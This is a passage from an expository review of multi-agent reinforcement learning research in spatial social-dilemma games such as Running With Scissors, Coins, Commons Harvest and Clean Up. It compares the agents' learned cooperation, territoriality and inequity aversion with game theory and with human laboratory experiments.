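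Players can see their own inventory but not anyone else's, though they can watch another player collect or notice which items have disappeared. This makes scouting worthwhile. It also makes feints possible, since a player could head for one pile in full view and then switch. Beattie and colleagues argue that the classical matrix game could not easily capture such feints.

Players also affect one another through the supply of items. In the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Agapiou and colleagues note that cooperate items often run out when many players go for them at once. A cooperator then finds it hard to score well because so many others are cooperating. A newcomer can also infer from the shortage that the others are not defecting.

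### One encounter, many encounters, many partners

The environments come in up to three versions, which differ in what follows an encounter.

| Version | Players | After an encounter | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Shot (rock-paper-scissors only) | 2 | The episode ends | Scouting and feints, but no retaliation in a later encounter |
| Repeated | 2 | Both players are away for 5 steps | Reciprocity with a known partner |
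| Arena | 8 | Both players are away for 50 steps | A choice of partner, and reputations if players can recognise one another |

Episodes of the Repeated and Arena versions last at least 1,000 steps, then have a 10% chance of ending every 100 steps, so they average about 2,000 steps. The uncertain ending matters in theory because if players knew which encounter was the last, they would have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the one before, and so on back to the start.

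According to Agapiou and colleagues, trained agents in the Repeated version usually have more than 50 encounters per episode, or roughly one every 40 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a payoff one encounter later is worth about 0.67 of a payoff now. By Garrido-Merchán's calculation for the same payoffs as Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, that is just enough for either grim trigger or tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation, although mixed inventories make the comparison approximate. In the Arena version, which has the same payoff table, the absence alone lasts 50 steps and the next partner will often be someone else, so direct reciprocity gives a learner much less reason to cooperate.

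### Scouting in rock-paper-scissors

The most thorough experiments in this family use a game with no scope for cooperation. *Options as responses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Running With Scissors, a two-player version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The map measured 13 by 21 squares and held 36 items, half of a fixed type and half of a random type. Each player saw only 4 by 4 squares. The episode ended when one player tagged the other or after 500 steps. Players received a reward only at the end of the episode, and it was at most 100 points.

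An agent can do badly in such a game because it chose rock when it should have chosen paper, or because it chose paper but collected it badly. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed an agent called OPRE, for "options as responses", to learn from these two kinds of mistake separately. Its lower level contained 16 behaviours, each a response to a situation the opponent might be in. Its upper level estimated the opponent's situation from the agent's own observations and weighted the behaviours accordingly. During training, but not during play, OPRE could check these estimates against what the opponent had observed.

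The researchers also trained a separate group of opponents, most of which received extra reward for collecting one particular kind of item. OPRE and more conventional agents all learned to beat these specialists when they trained directly against them. When the agents trained only against copies of their own design, OPRE still won most of its encounters with the specialists, whereas the conventional agents did barely better than chance (30 agents of each design). In a tournament of about 20 million games among 120 agents and the specialists, OPRE or a close variant of it took all of the top 16 places.

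These wins are good evidence of scouting. No strategy earns more than zero on average in a single round of ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an unknown specialist who is equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors. An agent can do better only by finding out what its opponent is collecting. In one recorded episode, OPRE crossed the map, looked at the opponent's pile of rocks, abruptly changed the weights on its behaviours, collected paper and tagged the opponent. Several of its 16 behaviours consisted largely of watching the opponent.

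Even so, OPRE earned much less per win after training against itself than after training against the specialists, because it had learned to hedge. Against an opponent with seven rock items and one each of paper and scissors, an agent that adds two paper items to its starting inventory wins about 27 points, and one that adds seven wins about 47. Committing strongly to one item earns more against a specialist, but an opponent that scouts can punish it. The rules also allow feints, but the study does not document any, since it measured tagging, items collected and time spent watching.

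Vezhnevets and colleagues repeated the tests in a larger arena with five players, where items grew back and the loser of each encounter was frozen for 50 steps. OPRE again did best against unfamiliar specialists. Beattie and colleagues later checked the game's incentives more directly by training a new agent against fixed opponents that each favoured one item. The agent learned to answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. The map therefore kept the strategic structure of the matrix game, but players also had to work out which response to make.

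### Dominance hierarchies without a map

A pecking order seems likely to form in Chicken in the Matrix, because players would benefit from a convention about who plays "hawk" (defects) and who gives way. Pecking orders do emerge among learning agents, but the clearest demonstration does not use a map.

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents on a game called Chicken Coop. Each episode paired the agents at random for one round of Chicken. Each agent observed only its opponent's identity. Two doves (cooperators) earned 0 each, two hawks lost 10 each, and a hawk facing a dove earned 5 while the dove lost 2. The researchers counted one agent as dominating another if, when the two met, it played hawk at a rate at least 55 percentage points higher.

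The populations formed stable hierarchies, usually with a clear order from top to bottom, but each agent's rank was arbitrary and varied across populations. Six agents form 15 pairs, so 32,768 patterns of dominance are possible. The 300 populations settled on 248 different patterns, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If dominance in each pair were decided at random, about 98% of patterns would contain a cycle.

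Such an order raises the average payoff. If agents could not tell one another apart, each would play hawk with probability 5/13 in the only stable outcome where all behave alike, and would lose about 0.77 points per round on average. With a settled order, the dominant agent gains 5 and the subordinate loses 2, an average gain of 1.5. The subordinate also loses less than it would by fighting.

To test whether recognition caused the hierarchies, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's identity with a random one in some encounters. They trained ten populations at each of eleven levels of this noise, and the difference in aggression within pairs shrank as the noise grew. They also placed some agents from established populations among untrained ones. Two experienced agents were enough for four newcomers to reproduce the old order among themselves with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with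 50% by chance. The experienced agents enforced the order by continuing to play hawk against agents they had dominated before.

A convention, its enforcement and its transmission to newcomers therefore require repeated meetings and recognisable opponents, but not space. A map could still affect them, for instance by letting a subordinate avoid the dominant player or by making opponents hard to identify, but the experiment did not test this.

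In Chicken in the Matrix, with payoffs of 3, 2, 5 and 0, two players can also take turns at hawk, a fairer arrangement that earns each of them 3.5 on average, compared with 3 if both always play dove. Strictly speaking, this violates the third condition for a social dilemma, that mutual cooperation should earn more than taking turns. Researchers who count "dove" choices may therefore mistake profitable turn-taking for a partial failure to cooperate.

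### Coins and STORM

Two simpler grid games serve as alternatives. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced Coins, whose rules contain no payoff table. Two players, each with a colour, collect coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. When a player picks up a coin, a new one of the same colour appears elsewhere.

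These rules produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two coins of each colour appear, and a greedy player wins half the races for coins of its partner's colour. Two restrained players earn 2 each, and two greedy players earn 0 each. A greedy player with a restrained partner earns 3, and the partner ends at −1, having taken one coin and lost 2 points. Unlike the "in the Matrix" games, Coins has a single action that is recognisably a defection, taking a coin of the partner's colour, so researchers can measure cooperation without classifying whole policies.

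That simplicity makes results in Coins harder to interpret. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, found that an agent without memory did as well in Coins as one with memory, although an agent that can't remember a defection shouldn't be able to punish it. They explained that the agent can infer a recent defection from the current positions of the pieces. If both players and a coin are on the same square, for example, the two have almost certainly just raced for the same coin. Coins also rewards speed. An experienced player can take every coin before a beginner reaches any, so the beginner learns nothing. A large gap in scores may therefore reflect one player's lack of access to coins rather than the other's clever strategy.

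STORM, short for "Spatial-Temporal Representations of Matrix Games", is closer to the Melting Pot family. *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of environments for fast hardware, describes it as an expansion of matrix games inspired by "in the Matrix" but with more randomness. In the version used in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), each player sees a 5 by 5 grid of squares, and the payoff of an encounter depends on one coin drawn at random from each inventory. In the worked example above, the row player would earn nothing 56% of the time and 4 points about 6% of the time, with the same average of 1.0. The incentives are unchanged, but the agents have to learn them from noisier rewards.

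The 2025 work also includes a version that hides the partner's position to rule out strategies that react to the partner. Comparing agents in the two versions would directly measure how much their behaviour depends on watching each other, which researchers studying the Melting Pot games usually have to infer.

### The same method with and without a map

Khan and colleagues come closest to comparing a matrix game with its "in the Matrix" version, because they trained the same kinds of agent on the plain repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, on Coins and on a Prisoner's Dilemma "in the Matrix". They studied opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence how its partner learns. The partner was an independent learner (a "naive learner" in their terms) that updated its policy after each episode. The shaping agent played a long series of episodes against it and changed its parameters only at the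 end of the series, to maximise its total reward. It could therefore gain from giving up reward early if that taught the partner a habit that benefited the shaping agent later.

They compared their own method, Shaper, with two older ones, M-FOS and Good Shepherd. Each pair in the table gives the shaping agent's reward, then its partner's. Rewards are per step in the plain game and per episode in the other two, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

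| Agent trained with a naive learner | Plain repeated game | Coins | "In the Matrix" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Another naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In the plain game, Shaper exploited its partner almost completely, leaving it worse off than it would have been with another naive learner. In the "in the Matrix" version, Shaper and its partner both earned about four times as much as two naive learners did, and their earnings were nearly equal. With the two older methods, the partner earned more than the shaping agent.

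This happened because Shaper changed which coins were left for its partner. Early in the series, Shaper picked up almost every coin, especially the defect coins. Its partner could then collect little except cooperate coins, earned a better reward with them than it was used to, and learned to prefer them. By the end, about 40% of Shaper's coins and 60% of its partner's were cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for naive learners. Shaper still cooperated less than its partner, so it was still exploiting its partner to some extent. The partner kept collecting about two coins per round, which suggests that Shaper wasn't simply depriving it of coins.

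This is the best evidence in the family that a map can change the social outcome, since the same method led to exploitation in one form of the game and mutual gain in the other. But it doesn't prove that space itself made the difference, because the partner was a simple table of probabilities in the plain game and a neural network with memory on the map, and the number of encounters per episode could vary only on the map. Shaper also exploited its partner in Coins, which is spatial too. The decisive feature seems to be that one player can use up the means of defecting, which is possible only in the version with separate cooperate and defect items.

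### What a richer matrix game could reproduce

A theorist could rebuild most of these behaviours without a map by adding the right features to a matrix game.

| Behaviour on the map | What a matrix game would need |
|---|---|
| Cooperating by degrees | A choice of percentages |
| Retaliating or forgiving after an encounter | Repetition |
| Scouting | A noisy signal of the partner's choice, available at a price |
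| Feinting | A visible first move that a player can reverse at a cost |
| Choosing whom to meet | More players and a stage for picking partners |
| Taking the items a partner needs | An action that restricts the partner's choices |

Researchers already use several of these features. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and use the full history of play to work out what kind of partner they face, which is the repeated game's counterpart to scouting. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) places players on a network where they meet only their neighbours, so links rather than distance determine who meets whom. Some maps, conversely, add very little. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) puts a game like Chicken on a fully visible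 5-by-5 grid, where players choose by walking to a "cooperation zone" or a "defection zone". Players don't need to scout on such a map, and they can switch choices in a few steps at most.

Low cooperation on a map is weak evidence about the map's effect, because learners often fail to cooperate in the matrix game too. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which learning agents frequently end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the game allows reciprocity and forgiveness. Khan and colleagues' naive learners ended up defecting in both the matrix game and the map version.

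A noisy repeated game thus accounts well for scouting, hedging and retaliation, but less well for Shaper's removal of the defect coins. A modeller could add an action that restricts a partner's choices, but would first have to think of it. On the map, players could do this without anyone writing it into the rules as an action, because a coin in one player's inventory is no longer available to the other.

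## Commons Harvest: depletion, exclusion and territory

The orchard in Commons Harvest is a common-pool resource, meaning that anyone can harvest it and overuse can destroy it, like a fishery or a pasture. Once players have stripped a patch, its apples never grow back, unlike those in Gathering.

Julien Perolat and colleagues introduced Commons Harvest for learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, modelling it on a task that Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) built for human participants in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*. It is thus one of the few spatial environments in which people and artificial agents have faced nearly the same problem.

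### What the last apples are worth

In Melting Pot's version, each apple earns 1 point. The probability that an empty apple square refills on each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. The table gives the yield of an isolated, plus-shaped patch of five apple squares, each within two squares of the other four, if players hold the stock at a given level and pick each new apple as soon as it grows.

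| Apples left standing | Chance per step that an empty square refills | Average yield per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.025 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch yields the most when three apples remain. A player that eats the third gains one apple, but the patch then takes about 67 steps to replace it, and in that time the group could have picked more than three. If the second apple is eaten as well, the wait grows to about 317 steps and the group forgoes nearly 16 apples. Once the last apple is gone, the patch produces nothing for the rest of the episode.

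Whether a player gains by holding back depends on how many others share the patch. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a steady harvest of 0.05 apples per step is worth 5 apples now, so a sole owner does better to leave the three apples that sustain it than to eat them for 3 points. If two players split the harvest equally, each share is worth only 2.5, and either player would do better to strip the patch, even if it trusted the other completely. A player who expects a rival to eat the last apples has no reason to leave them. In this example, an agent with this discount factor conserves the patch only if it can keep everyone else out.

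### What simpler commons games already predict

In a one-shot commons game, each player chooses only how much to take. A player who takes another unit keeps all of it but bears only part of the damage to the stock, so taking more is usually the better choice whatever the others do. The predicted outcome is that everyone overharvests, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin called the tragedy of the commons.

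Repetition weakens this prediction because, by the folk theorem, patient players can sustain restraint. However, a standard repeated game offers the same payoffs every round, whereas a stripped patch leaves no future harvest to reward anyone with. A theorist can model this depletion by letting the stock carry over between rounds, which produces a Markov game that still has no spatial layout.

Economic theory also predicts that someone who owns a resource and can fence it off will avoid overharvesting it, because the owner alone profits from future harvests. The theory explains less about how anyone would come to own part of a resource when all players start with equal access to it.

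The review *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster, Janssen and Leibo, 2024) points out that the rules of long-lasting fisheries mostly concern where, when and how people may fish, and seldom how much they may catch. A game in which players choose only how much to harvest can't represent most of those rules.

### Four measures of a group's behaviour

A group's score doesn't show whether its members shared the apples, fought over them or used them up early. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four measures for N players in an episode of T steps. R_i is player i's total reward, and E is the average over episodes.

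- **Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step: U = E[(R_1 + … + R_N) / T].
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ_i R_i).
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which players collect rewards: S = E[(t_1 + … + t_N) / N], where t_i is the average step at which player i receives one.
- **Peace** is the average number of players in the game at any moment: P = E[NT − (total steps that players spend removed by the beam)] / T.

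For example, if three players collect 30, 20 and 10 apples in 100 steps, efficiency is 0.6 and equality is 0.78. If one player took all 60, efficiency would be the same but equality would fall to 0.33, its minimum for three players. A group that harvests at an even pace for 1,000 steps has a sustainability of about 500, and one that harvests evenly but takes the last apple at step 500 has about 250.

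Two of the metrics, Sustainability and Peace, measure less than their names suggest. Sustainability rises whenever players collect their apples later, so slow learners can score well without exercising restraint. Peace counts removals but not threats, so if one agent holds a territory so firmly that the others stay away, the group will score as perfectly peaceful.

### Three phases of learning

The agents in the 2017 experiments were independent Q-learners with the same small networks as the default agents in Gathering. Apples were more likely to regrow than in Melting Pot, with a probability of 0.01 when one or two apples were nearby, 0.05 for three or four, and 0.1 for five or more. Each agent could fire a wide "time-out beam" that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps. A hit earned no points, as in Gathering.

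Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map, where a player moving at random would sometimes eat every apple. The agent learned a nearly optimal route that let the apples grow back. An agent trained this way could therefore learn to conserve apples when no one else was there to take the ones it left.

Groups on a large open map went through three phases, which the researchers called naivety, tragedy and maturity:

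1. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate what they came across and gradually stopped using the beam. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to the highest level it would ever reach.
2. The agents then became good at finding apples, and the orchard collapsed. By about step 500 of an episode, nothing was left and nothing could regrow. At the low point, agents collected fewer than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.
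3. From about episode 1,500, agents discovered that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. They first did so when apples were very scarce, then in times of greater and greater plenty. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

As individual agents get better at harvesting, the whole group, including those agents, can end up with less reward. A one-shot game predicts overharvesting but doesn't show that it results from the agents' growing skill.

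The researchers attribute the recovery to players being unable to eat while they are out of the game. Each hit takes away 25 player-steps of harvesting, so in a group of twelve, 160 hits in a 1,000-step episode would leave an average of eight players active. In a comparison run without the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability finished considerably lower.

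That comparison shows that the beam mattered, but not why. Agents may also have spread out to avoid being shot, which would have protected the patches even if few agents were out of the game at any moment. Removing agents at random, at the rate seen in the mature phase, would separate the effect of having fewer agents from the effect of avoidance.

The beam created a second dilemma. Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to compare policies that use the beam with policies that don't. Late in training, players who used it earned more however many others used it, so the only stable outcome was for everyone to use it. Yet the group earned most when seven players refrained. Shooting relieved pressure on the apples, but without a central decision to limit it, players shot more than was good for the group. A payoff table with only "harvest slowly" and "harvest quickly" as options would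 leave out this problem.

### How exclusion leads to ownership and inequality

Perolat and colleagues gave only one of twelve agents a working beam to see whether it would claim territory. That agent learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and harvest sustainably there, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. In repeated runs, the armed agent stayed within a smaller area than the unarmed ones and collected more apples.

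This supports the economic theory of ownership, and the property arose without anyone assigning it. The agent had no concept of a boundary and received no reward for holding one. However, the experimenters had made it the only agent able to use force, so the result doesn't show that territories would form on open ground among agents with equal power.

A second experiment gave all twelve agents the beam and instead varied the walls across four maps. Three maps had the same number and arrangement of apples. In one, each of four walled regions had a single entrance. Another added two entrances to each region, and a third had no inner walls. Rewards were more unequal where regions were easier to defend. On the single-entrance map, the agent that first learned to keep others out took far more than its share for a long time, though the rest eventually caught up. On the fourth map, one region had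 denser apples that grew back faster, and the others never caught up. With several entrances or no inner walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

Those three maps had the same apples, agents and beam, so the differences between them are good evidence that layout alone can change how a group divides a resource. The evidence that exclusion makes harvesting sustainable comes mainly from the experiment with a single armed agent, because the comparison of walled maps focused on inequality. Perolat and colleagues treat exclusion, sustainability and inequality as linked, which is plausible, but no single experiment in the study varied how easily agents could exclude others and reported all three.

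### Open, Closed and Partnership

Melting Pot turns this idea into three maps for seven players, all with the same kind of density-dependent regrowth.

| Map | Who can defend apples | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody can easily seal off a patch | Restraint by everyone, or constant policing |
| Closed | One player can guard a room's only entrance | Keeping others out, then harvesting sustainably alone |
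| Partnership | Two players can guard a room with two entrances | Trusting a partner to guard one entrance and to harvest with restraint |

In Closed, a player that holds the doorway faces much the same problem as a lone agent, so the social dilemma inside the room disappears. The dilemma remains for the players outside, who have little to harvest. Leibo and colleagues added a second entrance in Partnership so that agents would have to defend a territory in pairs. Each partner then relies on the other to keep intruders out of one door and to avoid overharvesting the room.

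This second form of trust is fragile. On the plus-shaped patch, for example, two equal sharers with ordinary patience would each prefer to strip it. The "good partner" agents that DeepMind trained as test companions avoid the problem by each guarding one door and collecting apples from only one side of the room. Each patch then has a single harvester, who again has a reason to conserve it. The designers trained this habit into the companions by heavily penalising them for crossing the middle, so it isn't evidence that selfish learners would divide the room this way on their own.

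Taking turns in the rooms could produce as many apples with less inequality, but Melting Pot's designers report that they have never seen agents learn to do it. Their score wouldn't reward the lower inequality either, because it averages rewards over the players being tested. A room controlled by one player scores the same as a room shared in turns if the total reward is the same.

The three maps allow a less exact comparison than the 2017 maps because they also differ in where the apples grow. meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, the documentation of an independent port, lists a higher regrowth probability on Open for a square with one neighbouring apple (0.0025 instead of 0.001). It also lists a beam range of three squares and a removal time of only four steps. If the port is faithful to the original, shooting in Melting Pot hardly reduces the number of harvesters and is mainly useful for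 sending an intruder back outside a guarded room.

A theorist could write a separate matrix game for each map: a seven-player game over one shared stock for Open, a game with no dilemma for the owner of a room for Closed, and a two-player game of trust for Partnership. But the theorist would first have to decide who can exclude whom, whereas on the map this depends on the number of doors and the reach of the beam.

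### People in a spatial commons

Janssen and colleagues had 33 groups of five people collect tokens on a grid of 29 by 29 squares. Participants moved with the arrow keys and earned 2 cents per token, and tokens grew back faster where more remained. A group that collected everything at once would get little more than the initial 210 tokens in a four-minute period. A group using the best strategy, which was to keep half the squares full until just before the end and then harvest the remaining tokens, could expect 665.

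Each group played six periods. In three consecutive periods, members could send text messages beforehand, pay one token to take two from another player, or do both. In the other three, they could do neither. Half of the treatments began with the three periods without these options.

Groups that started without either tool emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Communication raised harvests by about 92 tokens per group per period from a baseline of 298, according to the researchers' statistical model. Groups that could talk often agreed to wait for a set time before harvesting, and their harvests didn't drop significantly when they could no longer talk.

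Fines without communication did not help. Groups that gained the power to fine after three periods without it earned less than before, and fines had no detectable effect on the number of tokens harvested. The researchers suggest that a fine alone is hard to interpret, since it might be a response to taking too much, harvesting in the wrong place or moving too quickly. Fined players slowed down when people could talk, but otherwise behaved like everyone else. Without communication, 13% of fines also provoked one in return. Fines weakened earlier agreements too. Groups that had used them alongside communication did worse once both were gone, while groups that had only talked kept cooperating.

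In earlier commons experiments, where people simply chose a quantity each round, fines had often increased gross earnings. Janssen and colleagues took the difference as a warning against generalising from simple games, and it is the clearest sign in this literature that space and time can change conclusions about how people behave. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the new task also introduced real-time decisions and let players retaliate, and economists had already found weak cooperation in non-spatial games that allow retaliation.

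Human groups also formed territories. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), participants invented informal rules once they could talk face to face, and many groups divided the space among themselves. *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) let participants pay for a rule that split the grid into private plots, and about half did. The computer enforced the rule imperfectly. Groups that had experienced private plots still behaved differently after open access returned in the last round, when group earnings and inequality both rose.

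### What the agents reproduced

Both people and learning agents depleted the commons when they had no effective way to restrain each other, and both did so faster as they gained experience. The agents also reproduced human territorial behaviour and the inequality that can come with it. But Hertz and colleagues note that people who could talk tended to divide the space into equal regions. The agents instead took space by force, and the first to learn kept the most.

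The agents had no means of sending messages, so they could not reproduce the strongest result from human experiments, the effect of communication. Nor could they bargain, build a consensus or appeal to an official. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge these as conspicuous omissions, but suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a commons without such abilities. The agents did avoid depletion, but by keeping part of the group out of the game rather than by reaching agreements like those Ostrom documented in real fisheries and irrigation systems. Hughes and colleagues later gave agents in a similar game an aversion to inequality, and other researchers have used language models as players.

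The time-out beam helped the agents, while fines didn't help people who couldn't talk, but the two punishments work differently. A fined person loses tokens but can keep harvesting at full speed, so the resource benefits only if that person, or someone watching, decides to slow down. A player hit by the beam stops harvesting for 25 steps whether or not it learns anything. Perolat and colleagues defend the beam as more realistic because it acts within the game and not just on the score, but it also makes the recovery in their experiment weak evidence that the agents had learned to enforce a norm of restraint. Letting agents impose fines, or giving people a time-out beam, would show how much of the difference comes from the tool and how much from the players.

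## Clean Up: public goods, free riding and division of labour

In Clean Up, apples grow only while someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns no reward. The clean river is a public good, and each player would prefer that someone else cleaned it. Leaving apples unpicked, which protects the supply in Commons Harvest, does not help here. Researchers have used Clean Up in many studies of cooperation, and one team has compared people with learning agents on nearly identical versions of the game.

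### How waste slows the apples

Players earn 1 point for each apple they pick. On every step, new waste may appear in the river, with a probability of 0.5 in most experiments with artificial agents, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, give the probability that an apple grows back as:

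P = P_max × (H_d − F) / (H_d − H_a)

F is the share of the river that waste covers. When F is below H_a, apples grow at the maximum rate, P_max. When F reaches H_d, apples stop growing and waste stops accumulating. For the artificial agents, P_max was 0.03, H_a was 0 and H_d was 0.32.

| Share of the river under waste | 0% | 8% | 16% | 24% | 32% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of regrowth per step | 0.030 | 0.0225 | 0.015 | 0.0075 | 0 |

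Training episodes began with an empty orchard and too much waste for any apples to grow. Suppose the river has 100 squares and waste covers 32 of them. Clearing one square raises the chance of regrowth from zero to about 0.001, so an agent that then returns to the orchard will find almost nothing to eat. Someone has to clean for a while before anyone benefits. If the group cleans the whole river and then stops, waste will cover 32 squares again after about 64 steps, and apples will stop growing.

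To clean, a player stands near the waste and fires a short beam at it. In most of the research versions, a second beam deducts 50 points from another player and 1 point from the player who fires it. In Melting Pot's seven-player version, the second beam instead removes a player for 50 steps, according to *Clean Up*, the documentation of the independent port. Groups in that version can also fail by cleaning too much and leaving ripe apples unpicked.

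A player can't clean and harvest at the same time, and the apples a cleaner makes possible grow where other players are standing. A group therefore has to settle who goes to the river and when, as well as how much cleaning to do.

### The standard public goods game

In the version that economists usually run in the laboratory, n players each receive e tokens and decide at the same moment how many to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the total by M and divides it equally, so a player k who contributes c_k ends up with:

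u_k = e − c_k + (M/n) × (c_1 + … + c_n)

A typical experiment gives each of four players 20 tokens, with M = 1.6. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. Each player gets 32 if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes anything, but a lone free rider gets 44 when the other three contribute everything.

In a matrix public goods game, contributors get their share automatically. In Clean Up, contributing takes time, agents may clean well or badly, and they have to walk back to the orchard to collect any apples.

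The incentives also differ. In the standard game, a player always earns more by keeping a token, whatever the others do. Clean Up has the incentives of Chicken, greed without fear, as Guo and colleagues found with language-model agents. McKee and colleagues found the same pattern among 120 people who played in groups of five. They counted anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode as a cooperator, and compared the average number of apples collected by cooperators and by everyone else.

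| Apples collected | All four others cooperate | All four others defect |
|---|---|---|
| By a cooperator | 372 | 150 |
| By a defector | 466 | 110 |

A standard public goods game has the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so some of the difference in behaviour between the two games may come from payoffs that a different matrix game could reproduce.

The temptation to free ride was also weak on average. Within a group, each extra step of cleaning went with 0.97 fewer apples relative to the others. Across groups, each extra step of cleaning per member went with 3.69 more apples per member. If both relationships were causal, a player who cleaned for one more step would lose only about 0.04 apples (0.97 × 4/5 − 3.69/5), and each of the other four would gain about 0.93. These are correlations, so the estimate is rough, but it fits the table, where cleaning leaves a player better off when few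 others clean and much worse off when everyone else already does.

### Agents with envy and guilt

Ordinary reinforcement learners usually fail in Clean Up. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues built the economists' model of inequity aversion into learning agents. If player i earns r_i in a game with N players, its utility is:

U_i = r_i − α_i/(N − 1) × Σ_(j≠i) max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β_i/(N − 1) × Σ_(j≠i) max(r_i − r_j, 0)

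The α term penalises a player for earning less than others, which the researchers loosely call envy, and the β term, or guilt, penalises a player for earning more. If one of five players has 10 points and the rest have 6, the leader loses 4β and each of the others loses α. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, so in this example the leader would lose 0.2 points and each of the others would lose 5.

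The formula assumes that everyone's payoff arrives at once. On a map, one player may eat an apple now and another 20 steps later, and a step-by-step comparison would make them look unequal both times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time:

e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly past rewards lose weight. The running totals replace the rewards in the two penalty terms, and each agent can see everyone's total.

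This change makes a guilt weight of 0.05 much stronger than it looks, because the agent is penalized again on every step until the others catch up or the total fades. Suppose γλ is 0.97 and an agent eats one apple while the other four eat none. Its penalties are 0.05, 0.0485 and so on, which add up to about 1.3 points after discounting at 0.99 per step, more than the 1 point it got for the apple.

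Hughes and colleagues tested the two preferences separately in groups of five, using Clean Up and Harvest. Harvest closely resembles Commons Harvest, but its players can fine one another and can't remove anyone from the game.

| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | Failed to provide the public good | Overharvested |
| With guilt | Much higher returns, but nearly everyone had to have it | Slightly higher returns when all five had it |
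| With envy | No improvement | Much more sustainable, even when only one of the five had it |

In Clean Up, groups with guilt divided the labour, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, a single envious agent fined those that overharvested, and the apples lasted. But each fine took a combined 51 points from the two agents involved, equal to the value of 51 apples, and the groups lost a large part of their harvest this way.

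The researchers also delayed the penalties, so that agents received them some time after the inequality arose. Guilt then no longer helped in Clean Up, and neither did envy in Harvest. This is good evidence that the preferences work partly by giving agents an early signal about behaviour whose harmful effects come much later.

### Why the two games need different preferences

In Clean Up, an agent with guilt can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for others to eat, and it soon learns this by trial and error. Envy gives agents a reason to fine whoever is ahead, but the fine gives that player no particular reason to clean the river. In Harvest, the desired behaviour is to leave apples alone, and a fine that arrives just as a player strips a patch discourages stripping. Guilt works poorly in Harvest because who is ahead depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly.

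Hughes and colleagues show with a short calculation that guilt favours cooperation only when enough of the group already cooperates. In a large group, a cooperator earns c in the short run and a defector earns a larger amount, d. If a share s of the group cooperates, the average payoff is d − s(d − c), and a defector earns s(d − c) more than that. Guilt lowers the defector's payoff to d − βs(d − c), where β is now the total penalty for each point of advantage. Cooperating therefore gives the higher payoff only when βs is greater than 1. With β = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. For this reason, they warn that agents with guilt are easy to exploit.

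A matrix game can include envy and guilt, but its payoff table may not distinguish useful work from refraining from harmful harvesting, since both can mean giving up reward now for the group's later benefit. The difference mattered in these experiments because it determined what agents encountered while learning. But two games are too few to establish a general rule about public goods and commons, particularly as Clean Up and Harvest also differ in layout and in how apples grow.

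### Groups with mixed preferences

All the agents with guilt had the same preference, whereas people's preferences vary. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) represents each agent's preference as an angle, following Social Value Orientation, a measure from social psychology. At 0° an agent prefers to have all the reward itself, at 45° it prefers to earn as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it prefers the others to have everything. The agent's actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by its own. It receives a penalty proportional to the gap between this angle and its preferred one.

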